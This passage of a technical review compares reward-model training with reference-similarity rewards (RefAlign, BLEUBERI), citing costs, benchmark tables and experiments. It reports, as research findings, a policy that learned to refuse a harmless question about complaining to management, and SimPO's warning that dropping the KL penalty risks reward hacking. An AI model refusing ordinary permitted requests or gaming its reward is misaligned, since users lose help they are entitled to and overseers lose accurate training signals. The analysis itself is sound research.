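The actual cost was probably lower, because 500,000 is an upper limit. The paper also gives a rate of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for the whole team. Over 39 weeks, that makes 78,000 to 117,000 pairs, which would cost between $7,800 and $81,900. The paper does not explain why the two counts differ, but the lower one fits its advice that about 100,000 carefully chosen gold pairs are enough. Some of the paper's authors also labelled pairs without pay, which a company copying the project would have to pay someone to do.

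Automatic checking is cheap per pair, but there are many pairs. In a budgeting example, the paper assumes $0.50 for a gold pair, $0.05 for a silver pair and $0.01 for a pair in the second stage. At a cent each, 39 million pairs would cost $390,000, more than the upper bound for the human labels. These prices are illustrative and Skywork may have paid much less, but they show why the human labels can't safely be treated as the whole cost. The example also exceeds its own $50,000 budget, because 50,000 gold pairs and 500,000 silver pairs use all of it before the second stage begins.

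The paper reports using 64 H800 graphics processors and saving about 35% with larger batches, but it gives no running time. The fine-tuning run by Raghavendra and colleagues, which processed 10,000 examples for $1.75, allows a very rough estimate. At that rate, one pass over 26 million examples costs about $4,550. The real cost could easily be several times higher because a preference pair contains two answers and often a long conversation. Skywork also trained eight models after many trial runs. Each started from an existing Llama or Qwen model, whose training other companies had paid for.

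### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts a better policy

A developer can avoid this cost by downloading a finished reward model, but then has to choose one. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a full training run the gold standard for testing a reward model, but prohibitively expensive. Most developers therefore choose by benchmark accuracy.

Skywork trained policies on its reward model's scores. The table gives each reward model's accuracy at picking the best of four answers on RewardBench 2, and the trained policy's average score on four chat benchmarks.

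| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older Skywork 8B | 71.8 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older Skywork 27B | 75.3 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2 4B | 75.5 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2 8B | 84.1 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

More accurate reward models gave better policies, and both policies trained with the best one slightly outscored the official chat versions of the same models (40.2 and 51.2). But the Llama policies trained with the older 27B reward model and the new 4B one differ by 3.8 points, even though the two reward models score almost the same on RewardBench 2. The prompts came from Skywork's own pool of preference data, which probably favoured the V2 models. Four reward models from one company are also a small sample.

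In a larger test, reward models' benchmark accuracy predicted their usefulness in best-of-N sampling much better than in PPO training. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models on best-of-N sampling, in which a fixed language model writes several answers, here 16, and the reward model picks one. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the picks. The team then used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, with PPO. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised its average on nine tasks from 54.1 to about 60, roughly the level that DPO reached with the same preference data.

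Some reward models with top benchmark scores barely improved the policy when they came from a different model family. Results also dropped when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own reward model using the recipe of a leading one. Skywork's results suggest that a reward model from a different family can still help, since its Llama-based 8B model improved the Qwen policy more than its Qwen-based 4B model did. The two models also differ in size and accuracy, so this comparison does not refute the advice.

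Other experiments found an even weaker link. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) reported in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained each of four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in "true" reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Another reward model, a common substitute for human judges, provided the "true" reward, but the pattern was similar when a GPT model compared the outputs.

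Their explanation starts from how fast training promotes an answer y. In a simplified model of reinforcement learning, the push on the answer's raw score inside the policy is

π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) its reward and V the policy's average reward. Suppose that the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all other answers get −1. V is then about −0.82, and the push on the mediocre answer is 89 times as strong as the push on the best one. The policy settles on the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would lose accuracy on a benchmark, yet this policy would reach the best answer sooner. By the same formula, errors on answers that the policy almost never writes do little harm.

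So the same reward model can suit one policy and fail another. Benchmarks cannot capture this well because their answers usually come from models other than the policy, a problem that *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also raises. Shang and colleagues devised an accuracy measure that ignores errors on answers scoring below the policy's average. It usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but still correlated only weakly with them.

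Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an 8B scorer that did well on a fixed test set but gave almost the same high score to every answer in a GRPO group, which left the policy little to learn from. A 1.7B scorer with more varied scores trained a better policy. The researchers inspected only eight groups of four answers per scorer, so this is mainly an illustration.

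*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out a judgement with reasons. Their accuracy correlated only weakly with policy quality (0.22 to 0.38). On one of the benchmarks, though, all the models were between 73% and 76% accurate, and a range that narrow would weaken almost any correlation. On the same benchmark, a score that also checked the reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality. Together, these experiments support using benchmark accuracy to rule out poor reward models, and a short training run with the actual policy to choose among the good ones.

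### When a public reward model will do

The labelling cost of a reward model is paid once. Anyone can use the released Skywork weights without buying more labels, as *PoEM* (2026) did to train a policy. LxzGordon's *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B*, another public reward model, had 62,006 downloads in one month of 2026. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-70b-reward* has a free online endpoint and a licence that allows commercial use.

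A public reward model that fits the task weakens the cost argument for reference-based rewards. At the GPT-4o price of $0.0023 per answer, references for 100,000 maths prompts cost $230, while a user who downloads a reward model pays nothing for labels. Reference-based rewards then save money only on computing.

Skywork's reward model is less likely to suit languages and tasks that are rare in its training data. Over 95% of the pairs are in English and about 2.5% in Chinese, with all other languages making up the rest. Information seeking and coding make up 73% of the data, and role playing 0.4%. Public reward models also disagree with one another, so downloading one means accepting one team's view of a good answer. *PoEM* tried to reproduce the scores that Skywork's 8B model gave to different answers to the same prompt by combining the scores of other reward models. Five smaller Skywork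 models, trained on the same pairs, accounted for 87% of the variation, but nine models from other groups accounted for only 55%.

Building a new reward model for specialist work could be expensive. When Skywork's annotators found pairs that only a domain expert could judge, the team relied on language models with search tools rather than pay experts. At the $86 per expert assessment in *GDPval*, 100,000 gold pairs would cost $8.6 million. Far fewer might be enough for a narrow field, but Skywork's experiments do not test that.

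A reward model for a new policy in a familiar field costs less, since a developer can follow Malik and colleagues' advice and retrain a known recipe on a matching base model. That requires the recipe's data as well as its weights. Readers asked on the Hugging Face page of *Skywork-Reward-V2* for the 40 million preference pairs, and by May 2026 nobody had replied there.

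## RefAlign, which rewards similarity to a reference answer

Zhao and colleagues proposed RefAlign in 2025. It trains a policy with reinforcement learning, rewarding each output for its similarity to one reference answer, measured by BERTScore, instead of using a reward model's score. The experiments cover general chat, safety, and calibration, where a model has to state how sure it is of its answers.

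### Why similarity might work as a reward

The argument for RefAlign starts with HH, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people chose the more helpful or more harmless of two answers. Zhao and colleagues compared the chosen answers with the rejected ones and found a mean BERTScore F1 of only 0.054. A score that low must come from the rescaled version of BERTScore, on which unrelated sentences score about 0, so the two answers to an HH prompt have little more in common than two random sentences. With the chosen answer as the reference, an output that resembles the rejected one would score close to 0, and similarity could be used to distinguish good outputs from bad ones.

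The method also needs good answers to resemble one another more than they resemble bad ones, and the HH average of 0.054 measures only the similarity between good and bad answers. If someone asks what to buy their father for his birthday, one good answer may suggest a book on fishing and another a cooking class. If two good answers also typically score 0.054 against each other, BERTScore would rate a good answer with a different idea no higher than a bad one.

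A pilot on 600 prompts tested the idea more directly by comparing BERTScore with a trained reward model of 7 billion parameters. BERTScore won or tied in about 70% of cases, so the reward model won outright in about 30%. If 40% of the cases were ties, BERTScore would also have won about 30%, and the two would have done equally well.

Even matching a reward model would be a good result for a scorer trained without preference labels. But BERTScore had a reference answer to compare with, which a reward model does not need. The pilot also compared scorers rather than policies trained on their scores. Tests by Malik and colleagues showed that a scorer that does well on finished answers does not always train a better policy, so success in a pilot like this is not enough to show that a scorer will work well in training.

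### The reward and the update

RefAlign scores an output y with

reward = (1 + 1 / (C + |y|)) × BERTScore recall

where |y| is the length of the output in tokens and C is a constant, set to 40 in the chat experiment. The embeddings there come from bart-large-mnli, an existing model with 407 million parameters.

Recall favours long outputs, since more words give each reference token more chances of a match, and the factor in front of it is there to push the other way. It pushes very weakly. Take an output of 60 tokens with a recall of 0.80, and one of 360 tokens with a recall of 0.82:

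(1 + 1/100) × 0.80 = 0.808

(1 + 1/400) × 0.82 = 0.822

The long output gets the higher reward, although it is six times the length and covers the reference only slightly better. Adding 300 tokens increases the reward once they raise recall from 0.80 to about 0.806. The length factor is at most 1.025, its value for an empty output, so the correction for length is worth at most 2.5% of the reward. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the factor had only a marginal effect on answer length, as did their other measure, truncating over-long references.

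For each prompt the policy writes K answers, with K = 2 in the main experiments. Training then uses

advantage = reward − mean reward of the K answers, clipped to lie between −ε and ε

If the two outputs above came from the same prompt, their mean reward would be 0.815 and their advantages about −0.007 and +0.007. With the chat experiment's ε of 0.1, clipping affects a pair of answers only when their rewards differ by more than 0.2. RefAlign's clipping limits the advantage, unlike GRPO's.

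RefAlign also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In a group of two, that division would turn any gap in similarity, however small, into the same pair of advantages. Without it, a tiny gap has a tiny effect, which seems sensible for a score that can't reliably separate answers of nearly equal quality.

RefAlign then uses the advantage in an ordinary REINFORCE update, with no critic and no KL penalty. *SimPO* also omits the penalty. It attributes the small drift it observed to a small learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of language models, but warns that training without such a penalty could in principle lead to reward hacking. RefAlign's chat policy was also trained with a small learning rate (8 × 10⁻⁷) and for only one pass through its prompts. In a longer run, only the reward would constrain the policy.

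### Results on general chat

For the chat experiment, Zhao and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Because the dataset had no high-quality human answers to use as references, Llama 3.3 70B wrote three answers to each prompt, and a judge model compared them to choose the reference.

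The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a policy's answers to 805 questions with its own answers. Unlike the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Starting model | Training | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 26.0 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | SimPO | 44.7 | 40.5 |
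| Llama 3 8B | RefAlign | 38.9 | 47.0 |
| Mistral 7B | none | 17.1 | 14.7 |
| Mistral 7B | SFT on the references | 21.0 | 20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 26.8 | 24.9 |
| Mistral 7B | SimPO | 32.1 | 34.8 |
| Mistral 7B | RefAlign | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| Mistral 7B | SimPO on pairs ranked by BERTScore | 35.9 | 40.7 |

On Llama, RefAlign leads SimPO by 6.5 points on raw win rate but trails it by 5.8 on length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. It also trails DPO slightly on the length-controlled measure. RefAlign's answers were longer, as one would expect from its reward. Some of the extra length may have been useful to readers, but neither win rate measures how much.

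On Mistral, RefAlign and SimPO score about the same, since the differences of 0.1 and 0.6 points are smaller than the standard deviation of 1.4 points that *SimPO* reports for its own raw win rate. RefAlign's answers averaged 2,379 characters, compared with 2,091 for SimPO and 1,518 before training. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems, RefAlign won 18.3%, between DPO (16.3%) and SimPO (21.0%).

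The SFT row is the most informative about the method, because that policy started from the same Mistral model and imitated the same reference answers, yet finished more than 10 points behind RefAlign on both measures. RefAlign's benefit therefore came partly from how training used the 70B model's answers, not only from having access to them. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi et al., 2026) likewise reports that imitating references worked less well than using them with a judge model that gives the feedback.

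The last row of the table is a hybrid that uses similarity to label preference pairs and then trains on them with SimPO's loss. During training, the policy generated three answers to each prompt, and their BERTScores against the reference determined which were chosen and rejected. This policy beat every other Mistral policy in the table and won 24.1% on Arena-Hard. Similarity seems to work at least as well for labelling preference pairs as for replacing them, though this policy's answers were the longest of the three methods, at 2,492 characters.

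Training on similarity to a reference failed on another task. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trains a model to reconstruct a text from a language model's internal activations. The researchers used BERTScore F1 to pick the better and worse reconstructions and ran DPO on about 18,000 such pairs. BERTScore hardly changed, and a judge model's scores for gist and detail fell slightly. Training on pairs chosen by the judge's scores for gist or for detail raised both scores substantially, even though BERTScore went down. Errors such as a wrong name in an otherwise faithful sentence matter in this task but barely affect similarity. Chat questions with many acceptable answers are probably more forgiving. The result is a reason for caution about using BERTScore on detailed content, not a failed replication of RefAlign, because the metric and the training method also differed.

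### A stronger teacher or a better method

Zhao and colleagues copied the DPO and SimPO results in the table from *SimPO* rather than training those policies themselves. In *SimPO*, the policy's starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, a small ranking model called PairRM scored them, and the best and worst became a preference pair. The SimPO policy thus learned from answers by its own starting model, while the RefAlign policy learned from selected answers by a model about nine times its size. Any difference between the two policies could come from the larger model's answers as easily as from the difference in method.

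*SimPO* contains an experiment that indicates how much the source of the labels matters. Its authors ranked the Llama policy's answers again with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, and repeated the training:

| Llama 3 8B policy | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, PairRM labels | 40.3 | 37.9 |
| DPO, ArmoRM labels | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| SimPO, PairRM labels | 44.7 | 40.5 |
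| SimPO, ArmoRM labels | 53.7 | 47.5 |
| RefAlign, 70B references | 38.9 | 47.0 |

Better labels from ArmoRM raised SimPO's raw win rate by 7.0 points and DPO's by 9.6. SimPO's gain is slightly larger than RefAlign's lead over the original SimPO. With these labels, both methods match RefAlign on raw win rate and far exceed it on length-controlled win rate, and neither needs answers from a 70B model. This approach requires a reward model, which RefAlign was meant to avoid, but on these figures a developer who can download a good one has little reason to reward similarity to a reference answer instead.

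A fair comparison would give both methods the same teacher, for instance by having Llama 3.3 70B rank the pairs for SimPO. The hybrid policy is close to this because it uses SimPO's loss with labels derived from the 70B references. It gained 3.8 points (length-controlled) and 5.9 points (raw) over SimPO with PairRM labels. But it also generated fresh answers throughout training, whereas the original SimPO run used a fixed set, so the gains have at least two possible causes.

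The choice of teacher also affects how much computing is needed. The computing needed to generate text is roughly proportional to the size of the model and the number of tokens. Three references from a 70B model therefore take about six times as much computing as five answers from a 7B policy (3 × 70 = 210 against 5 × 7 = 35), if all the answers are equally long. Zhao and colleagues ran a compressed version of the 70B model, which takes less computing, and the same references can be reused in later training runs. Still, leaving out the reward model saves little computing in the first run if a much larger model has to write the references.

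### Safety with two sets of references

The safety experiment kept the method and changed the references. The policy began as a reproduction of Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-following model. Its training prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset whose answers carry labels for helpfulness and safety. Each prompt had a helpful reference and a harmless one, and every output received a separate advantage for its similarity to each:

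advantage = helpfulness advantage + 4 × harmlessness advantage

An output with a helpfulness advantage of +0.02 and a harmlessness advantage of −0.01 therefore gets −0.02, and training makes it less likely. For most prompts, one answer served as both references, so the harmlessness term dropped out.

The opponent was Beaver-v3.0, the product of three rounds of PPO with a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, both trained on human preference data. GPT-4o compared the policies' answers with Beaver's on 83 inappropriate questions, such as how to find and publish someone's private details. Zhao and colleagues give percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of questions:

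| Policy compared with Beaver-v3.0 | Harmlessness: wins / ties / losses | Helpfulness: wins / ties / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B before training | 14 / 16 / 53 | 11 / 9 / 63 |
| Beaver-v2.0 | 30 / 21 / 32 | 24 / 17 / 42 |
| RefAlign, references from the dataset | 12 / 9 / 62 | 32 / 14 / 37 |
| RefAlign, references from Llama 3.3 70B | 40 / 19 / 24 | 41 / 13 / 29 |

RefAlign won 14.5% of the harmlessness comparisons when the references were the dataset's own answers. The Alpaca model had won 16.9% before training, so training made the policy more helpful but no safer. The harmlessness win rate was 48.2% with references from Llama 3.3 70B. The two runs used a similar number of examples, the same starting model and the same similarity measure, so nearly all of the improvement must come from the references.

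Zhao and colleagues blame low-quality answers and labels in the original dataset. Preference pairs probably tolerate such answers better. A comparison between two mediocre answers still shows which is better, and a reward model that has learned what makes one better can give a high score to an answer that surpasses both. A similarity reward is highest for the reference itself, so if the reference is mediocre, the model is trained towards a mediocre answer.

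With the same Llama references, other settings gave lower harmlessness win rates. Using METEOR as the similarity measure gave 28.9%, and using EmbedLlama, which compares embeddings from a language model and does not depend on length, gave 20.5%. A different baseline for the harmlessness advantage gave 27.7%, and sampling four answers instead of two gave 42.7%. The 48.2% is therefore the best of several attempts on the same 83 questions, where each question is worth 1.2 points, and the lead might well be smaller on new questions. The gap between the two sets of references is large enough that it would remain.

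### Inherited refusals

Llama 3.3 70B often answered inappropriate requests in the training set with a sentence beginning "I cannot". These refusals became reference answers like any others, so the policy was rewarded for giving similar responses.

The effect appears in a second evaluation, on about 3,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The Beaver project's reward model scored each answer for helpfulness, and its cost model scored each for harm. RefAlign's answers, like those of the later Beaver models, were much less harmful than Alpaca's, but they fell into two clusters, one of them low in both harm and helpfulness. Zhao and colleagues attribute that cluster to inappropriate questions that the policy had learned to refuse.

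The policy was also too cautious with some harmless questions. When asked how to complain to the management after an insult, it said it could not give specific advice on making a complaint, but then advised writing down what happened, keeping any messages, noting the names of witnesses, and being clear and concise with the manager. The Beaver reward model scored this answer at −3.04. When asked about getting at classified information, the policy refused and pointed to legal sources, and that answer scored 2.08.

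A recall-based reward might be expected to produce that mixture of refusal and advice, because an output that contains the words of a refusal matches a refusing reference well, and whatever follows barely lowers its score. One example can't show how often this happens, and the policy may have learned the phrase in some other way. But what the policy refuses does depend on the references, so a developer who disagrees with the teacher about what to refuse has to find and rewrite the relevant ones. Filtering out every answer that begins with a refusal would be easy, but it would also remove the examples that made the policy safer.

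### Calibration

In the calibration experiment, the policy gives an answer with a confidence score, which should be high when the answer is good. This comparison is fairer than the one on general chat because RefAlign and its main baseline, a PPO method called CONQORD, used the same training dataset. CONQORD trained a reward model on the preference pairs, while RefAlign used only the preferred answers, as references.

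RefAlign adds a second reward, adapted from CONQORD, to the similarity advantage. For two answers to one prompt it is

confidence reward = (c₁ − c₂) × (reward₁ − reward₂)

and half of it goes into the advantage of each answer. Suppose that the answers have similarity rewards of 0.80 and 0.70 and confidence scores of 0.9 and 0.6. The confidence reward is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so the advantages change from +0.05 and −0.05 to +0.065 and −0.035. Had the worse answer been the more confident one, both advantages would have gone down by 0.015.

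The usual measure of success is expected calibration error, the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by confidence. Lower is better. A model that is right on 40% of its answers with 90% confidence has an error of 0.5 in that bin. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and Natural Questions contains factual queries.

| Model | TruthfulQA: before / CONQORD / RefAlign | Natural Questions: before / CONQORD / RefAlign |
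|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.633 / 0.186 / 0.018 | 0.459 / 0.227 / 0.014 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.589 / 0.494 / 0.016 | 0.389 / 0.292 / 0.021 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.213 / 0.147 / 0.138 | 0.359 / 0.237 / 0.130 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.338 / 0.023 / 0.145 | 0.226 / 0.028 / 0.254 |

RefAlign had lower error than CONQORD on three of the four models, and much lower error on the two Llamas. On Mistral its error was much higher than CONQORD's, and on Natural Questions it left Mistral slightly worse calibrated than before. Nothing in the method explains why Mistral is the exception, so a developer using another model would have to test RefAlign on it.

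Accuracy changed less. On TruthfulQA it rose from 24% to 35% for Llama 2 7B and from 31% to 44% for the 13B model, but fell from 42% to 40% for Zephyr. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence reward is partly responsible, because it also rewards a poor answer given with low confidence. In the example above, it reduced the penalty on the worse answer by almost a third.

A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence scores don't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is correct 35% of the time and always states a confidence of 35% has an error of zero. The table is therefore evidence that RefAlign corrected the overconfidence of the Llama models, which is useful, but not that their confidence scores show which answers to trust.

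### Where preferences still come in

The subtitle of the RefAlign paper describes the method as alignment without binary human preference data. This is accurate for the training loop, which uses no rejected answers and trains no model on pairs. Preferences enter before that, when somebody decides which answer should be the reference.

All three RefAlign experiments used preference judgements to obtain their references. For general chat, a judge model compared three candidates for every prompt, so a developer who kept the two losing answers would have two preference pairs per prompt. For safety, Llama 3.3 70B wrote two answers to each prompt and labelled which was more helpful and which was more harmless. Another safety run took its references from PKU-SafeRLHF and relied on that dataset's existing labels. For calibration, the references were the chosen answers in a preference dataset. None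 of the experiments required new human labels, but this is not specific to RefAlign, because DPO and SimPO can also train on pairs labelled by a model.

The selection step may not matter much when the teacher is strong. If a 70B model's three answers are about equally good, picking one at random would do nearly as well, and the method's subtitle would then be fully accurate. An easy test would be to train one policy on the selected references and another on random ones.

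A larger gap is that Zhao and colleagues say they have not tried human-written answers as references, though they describe them as the gold standard in theory. Their good results on chat and safety come from references written by another language model, in a style the policy could probably approach without much change. A human expert may answer in two blunt sentences or leave out what seems obvious, and an output that makes the same points in a chatbot's usual style would share few words with that answer. BERTScore allows for some paraphrase, but it is unknown whether it allows for this much. For now, the experiments support RefAlign as a way to pass on a stronger model's preferences, but they give no direct evidence that it can learn people's preferences from human-written answers.

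## BLEUBERI, which rewards word overlap with a reference answer

RefAlign left open whether a policy can learn from a similarity reward when people wrote the reference answers. BLEUBERI, which Chang and colleagues posted in May 2025 and published at NeurIPS that year, comes closer to answering this, because people wrote 45.2% of the reference answers in its pool of prompts. Its reward is BLEU, which only counts matching runs of words. The team also trained a policy with a reward model, using the same prompts, starting model and algorithm. Zhao and colleagues had no such comparison for general chat.

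Before training anything, Chang and colleagues measured how often BLEU picks the answer that a person preferred.

### Agreement with people's choices

The test prompts come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. Chang and colleagues drew a sample that excluded ties and very short or very long texts. They then had nine other language models answer each prompt to supply references, and kept the 889 prompts that all nine had answered. A scorer agrees with the user if it gives the higher score to the answer the user chose, so random guessing would agree about 50% of the time.

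| Scorer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5 0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always prefer the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% |
| Skywork 8B reward model (older version) | 76.7% |
| Skywork 27B reward model (older version) | 77.6% |

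The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the 27B reward model, which would put it below the 8B model. With either figure, BLEU is slightly behind the reward models.

The length rule is a better baseline than guessing, because any scorer can gain some agreement just by favouring long answers. BLEU with five references beats the rule by 9.1 points, and the 8B reward model beats it by 11.6. The difference between the two scorers is about 22 of the 889 choices. However, BLEU had five answers from strong models for comparison, while the reward model was given only the prompt and the answer.

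Agreement rose as the team added references, up to five, but some of that rise may come from which references they added rather than how many. The set of two contained Gemini and DeepSeek-V3. The team didn't add Claude, one of the best single references, until the set of four. Since one Claude reference already gives over 72% agreement, the other four add about two points at most.

When the references came from Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, BLEU agreed with users less often than the length rule did. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the top-ranked model on Chatbot Arena at the time, but its references also did worse than Claude's, probably because of their length. They were 4.5 times as long as the answers being scored, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across the reference models, a larger gap in length went with less agreement with users (a correlation of −0.78).

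Chang and colleagues suggest that a long text contains so many unmatched n-grams that they drown out the useful ones. The brevity penalty offers a second explanation. Take two answers of 100 and 120 words. Against a reference of 450 words, their penalties are

exp(1 − 450/100) = 0.030 and exp(1 − 450/120) = 0.064

so the shorter answer needs more than twice the n-gram precision to win. With a reference of 160 words the penalties are 0.55 and 0.72, and the shorter answer needs only 1.3 times the precision. A very long reference therefore pushes BLEU towards the length rule. Removing the penalty is no remedy, because agreement also fell when the team used n-gram precision alone.

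One of the paper's examples illustrates what BLEU picks up when it works. A user asked whether some financial advice was fraudulent and wanted the reply in JSON, a structured data format, with fields for the reasoning and the final answer. Two models correctly called the advice fraudulent. The reply in JSON scored 8.7 out of 100, and the one in ordinary sentences scored 2.7. The reference was also in JSON, so the field names matched. In another example, the better answer scored higher partly because it gave the world's population in 2000 as 6.1 billion, as the reference did. Neither match requires any understanding of the text, but a good reference contains the requested format and the right number, which a bad answer often lacks.

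BLEU works less well where correct answers can look very different. BLEUBERI repeated the comparison on 18,219 Arena examples, with Claude's answers as references. BLEU came closest to the reward models in writing and coding, and did poorly in maths and reasoning, where one result can take many equivalent forms. The version of BLEU it used may also badly split equations and text in languages that put no spaces between words. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) reviews earlier work and concludes that overlap and embedding metrics correlate poorly with human preferences on long answers. BLEUBERI's Arena sample left out answers of more than 512 tokens, so it doesn't show how well BLEU works on longer ones.

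ROUGE-L and BERTScore matched users' preferences about as often as BLEU did. Averaging BLEU with the reward model's score, after putting both on the same scale, worked better than either alone.

### Training with BLEU

Chang and colleagues took 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from the public dataset behind Tulu 3 and used the existing answers as references. They scored the starting model's answers to all the prompts with BLEU and kept the 5,000 prompts with the lowest scores. On these "hard" prompts, they trained two policies with GRPO for one pass, sampling eight answers per prompt. One policy's reward was BLEU, and the other's was the score from the older Skywork 8B reward model. They trained a third policy on the references with SFT.

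Training started from the base versions of the two Qwen models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B was too weak for this, so it first went through SFT on all 50,000 answers. GPT-4.1 mini judged the models on four sets of chat prompts, and the table shows their average scores out of 100.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Llama, SFT on the pool) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
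| GRPO with a random reward | 35.3 | – | – |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| SFT, as many updates as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Official chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

The random reward is a useful control because earlier work had found that Qwen models can improve at maths even when the reward is noise. A gain after training on BLEU might therefore have had nothing to do with BLEU. With a random reward here, the 7B model hardly changed and the 3B model got worse.

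On the 7B model, training with BLEU improved the score by 10.3 points, and training with the reward model improved it by 11.6. The 1.3-point difference comes entirely from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on which the policy trained with the reward model scored 76.8 and the one trained with BLEU scored 70.8. On the other three sets, about 2,000 prompts in total, the two policies were within 0.6 points of each other. In a smaller experiment with only the 1,000 hardest prompts, BLEU scored 45.3 and the reward model 44.1. Differences of about one point between single training runs are too small to rank the two rewards.

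The result is clearer for the 3B model. Training with BLEU improved it by 3.7 points and training with the reward model improved it by 6.1, with the reward model's policy scoring higher on all four sets. On Llama, one pass of SFT slightly beat both rewards. None of the three Llama policies moved far from the starting point, perhaps because Llama had already been trained once to imitate these references.

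Creative writing may be a hard case for a single reference, because a request has many good answers that share few words. On the creative tasks in WildBench, one of the four sets, the 7B policy trained with BLEU scored 66.7 and the one trained with the reward model scored 67.2, both up from 51.3. The 3B policy trained with BLEU was again further behind, at 58.4 against 61.5.

### Imitating the same answers for longer

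One pass of SFT involves far fewer updates than one pass of GRPO, which samples eight answers to every prompt. Chang and colleagues therefore also ran SFT for 1,250 updates, the same number as GRPO. On the 7B model, SFT then nearly matched the reward model and scored 1.2 points higher than BLEU. On the 3B model, it gave the best result, 3.9 points higher than BLEU.

This weakens the case for any reward that needs a reference answer, because a developer who has the references can train the policy to imitate them instead. An SFT update also takes less compute, since the policy does not have to generate responses first. In RefAlign's experiment on Mistral, however, imitation scored more than 10 points below the similarity reward. The Mistral policy already followed instructions when training began, whereas the Qwen base models still had to learn to do so, and imitation teaches that well.

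Across the four sets, the 7B policy trained with one pass of SFT averaged 947 tokens per answer, compared with 686 for the BLEU policy and 554 for the reward model's policy. The SFT policy also repeated itself more. A developer might prefer the BLEU policy for that reason, but should check the longer SFT run for length and repetition before choosing reinforcement learning.

Other researchers have since tested BLEU as a reward, with less favourable results. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen base models on 10,000 prompts. GPT-4o mini wrote the references, and the reward model was the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 8B. The scores are averages over five benchmarks, so they are not comparable with those above.

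| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 9.6 |
| GRPO with a random reward | 12.6 | 11.0 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 31.6 | 23.8 |
| SFT | 36.3 | 26.7 |
| GRPO with the reward model | 37.3 | 28.8 |
| GRPO with key points and style checks | 39.8 | 31.1 |

BLEU again did far better than a random reward and achieved about three quarters of the reward model's gain, but it finished behind SFT on both models. When training began from the official chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, BLEU lowered the average from 40.9 to 39.4, while the reward model raised it to 44.3. The chat model may already have been too good to gain much from resembling GPT-4o mini.

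Jiang and colleagues picked their prompts at random and used a stronger reward model, and both differences probably hurt BLEU here. They were also promoting a rival method, the one in the last row of the table, but that wouldn't explain why BLEU did badly while the reward model did well. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) ran their own evaluation of the released BLEUBERI models and also concluded that a strong reward model is the better training signal. They trained their own policies with the same older Skywork 8B reward model that Chang and colleagues used, but on 7,500 real user requests, so the prompts may account for some of the difference in results.

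The rival method is also a reference-based reward, and it addresses a real weakness of BLEU, which gives a matching "of the" as much credit as a matching fact. GPT-4o mini first lists the key points of the reference and picks out a few keywords for each, about 15% of the text in all. For each key point, the reward takes the longest common subsequence of keywords, which ROUGE-L computes over whole texts, and sets

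score = length of that subsequence / number of keyword occurrences in whichever text has more

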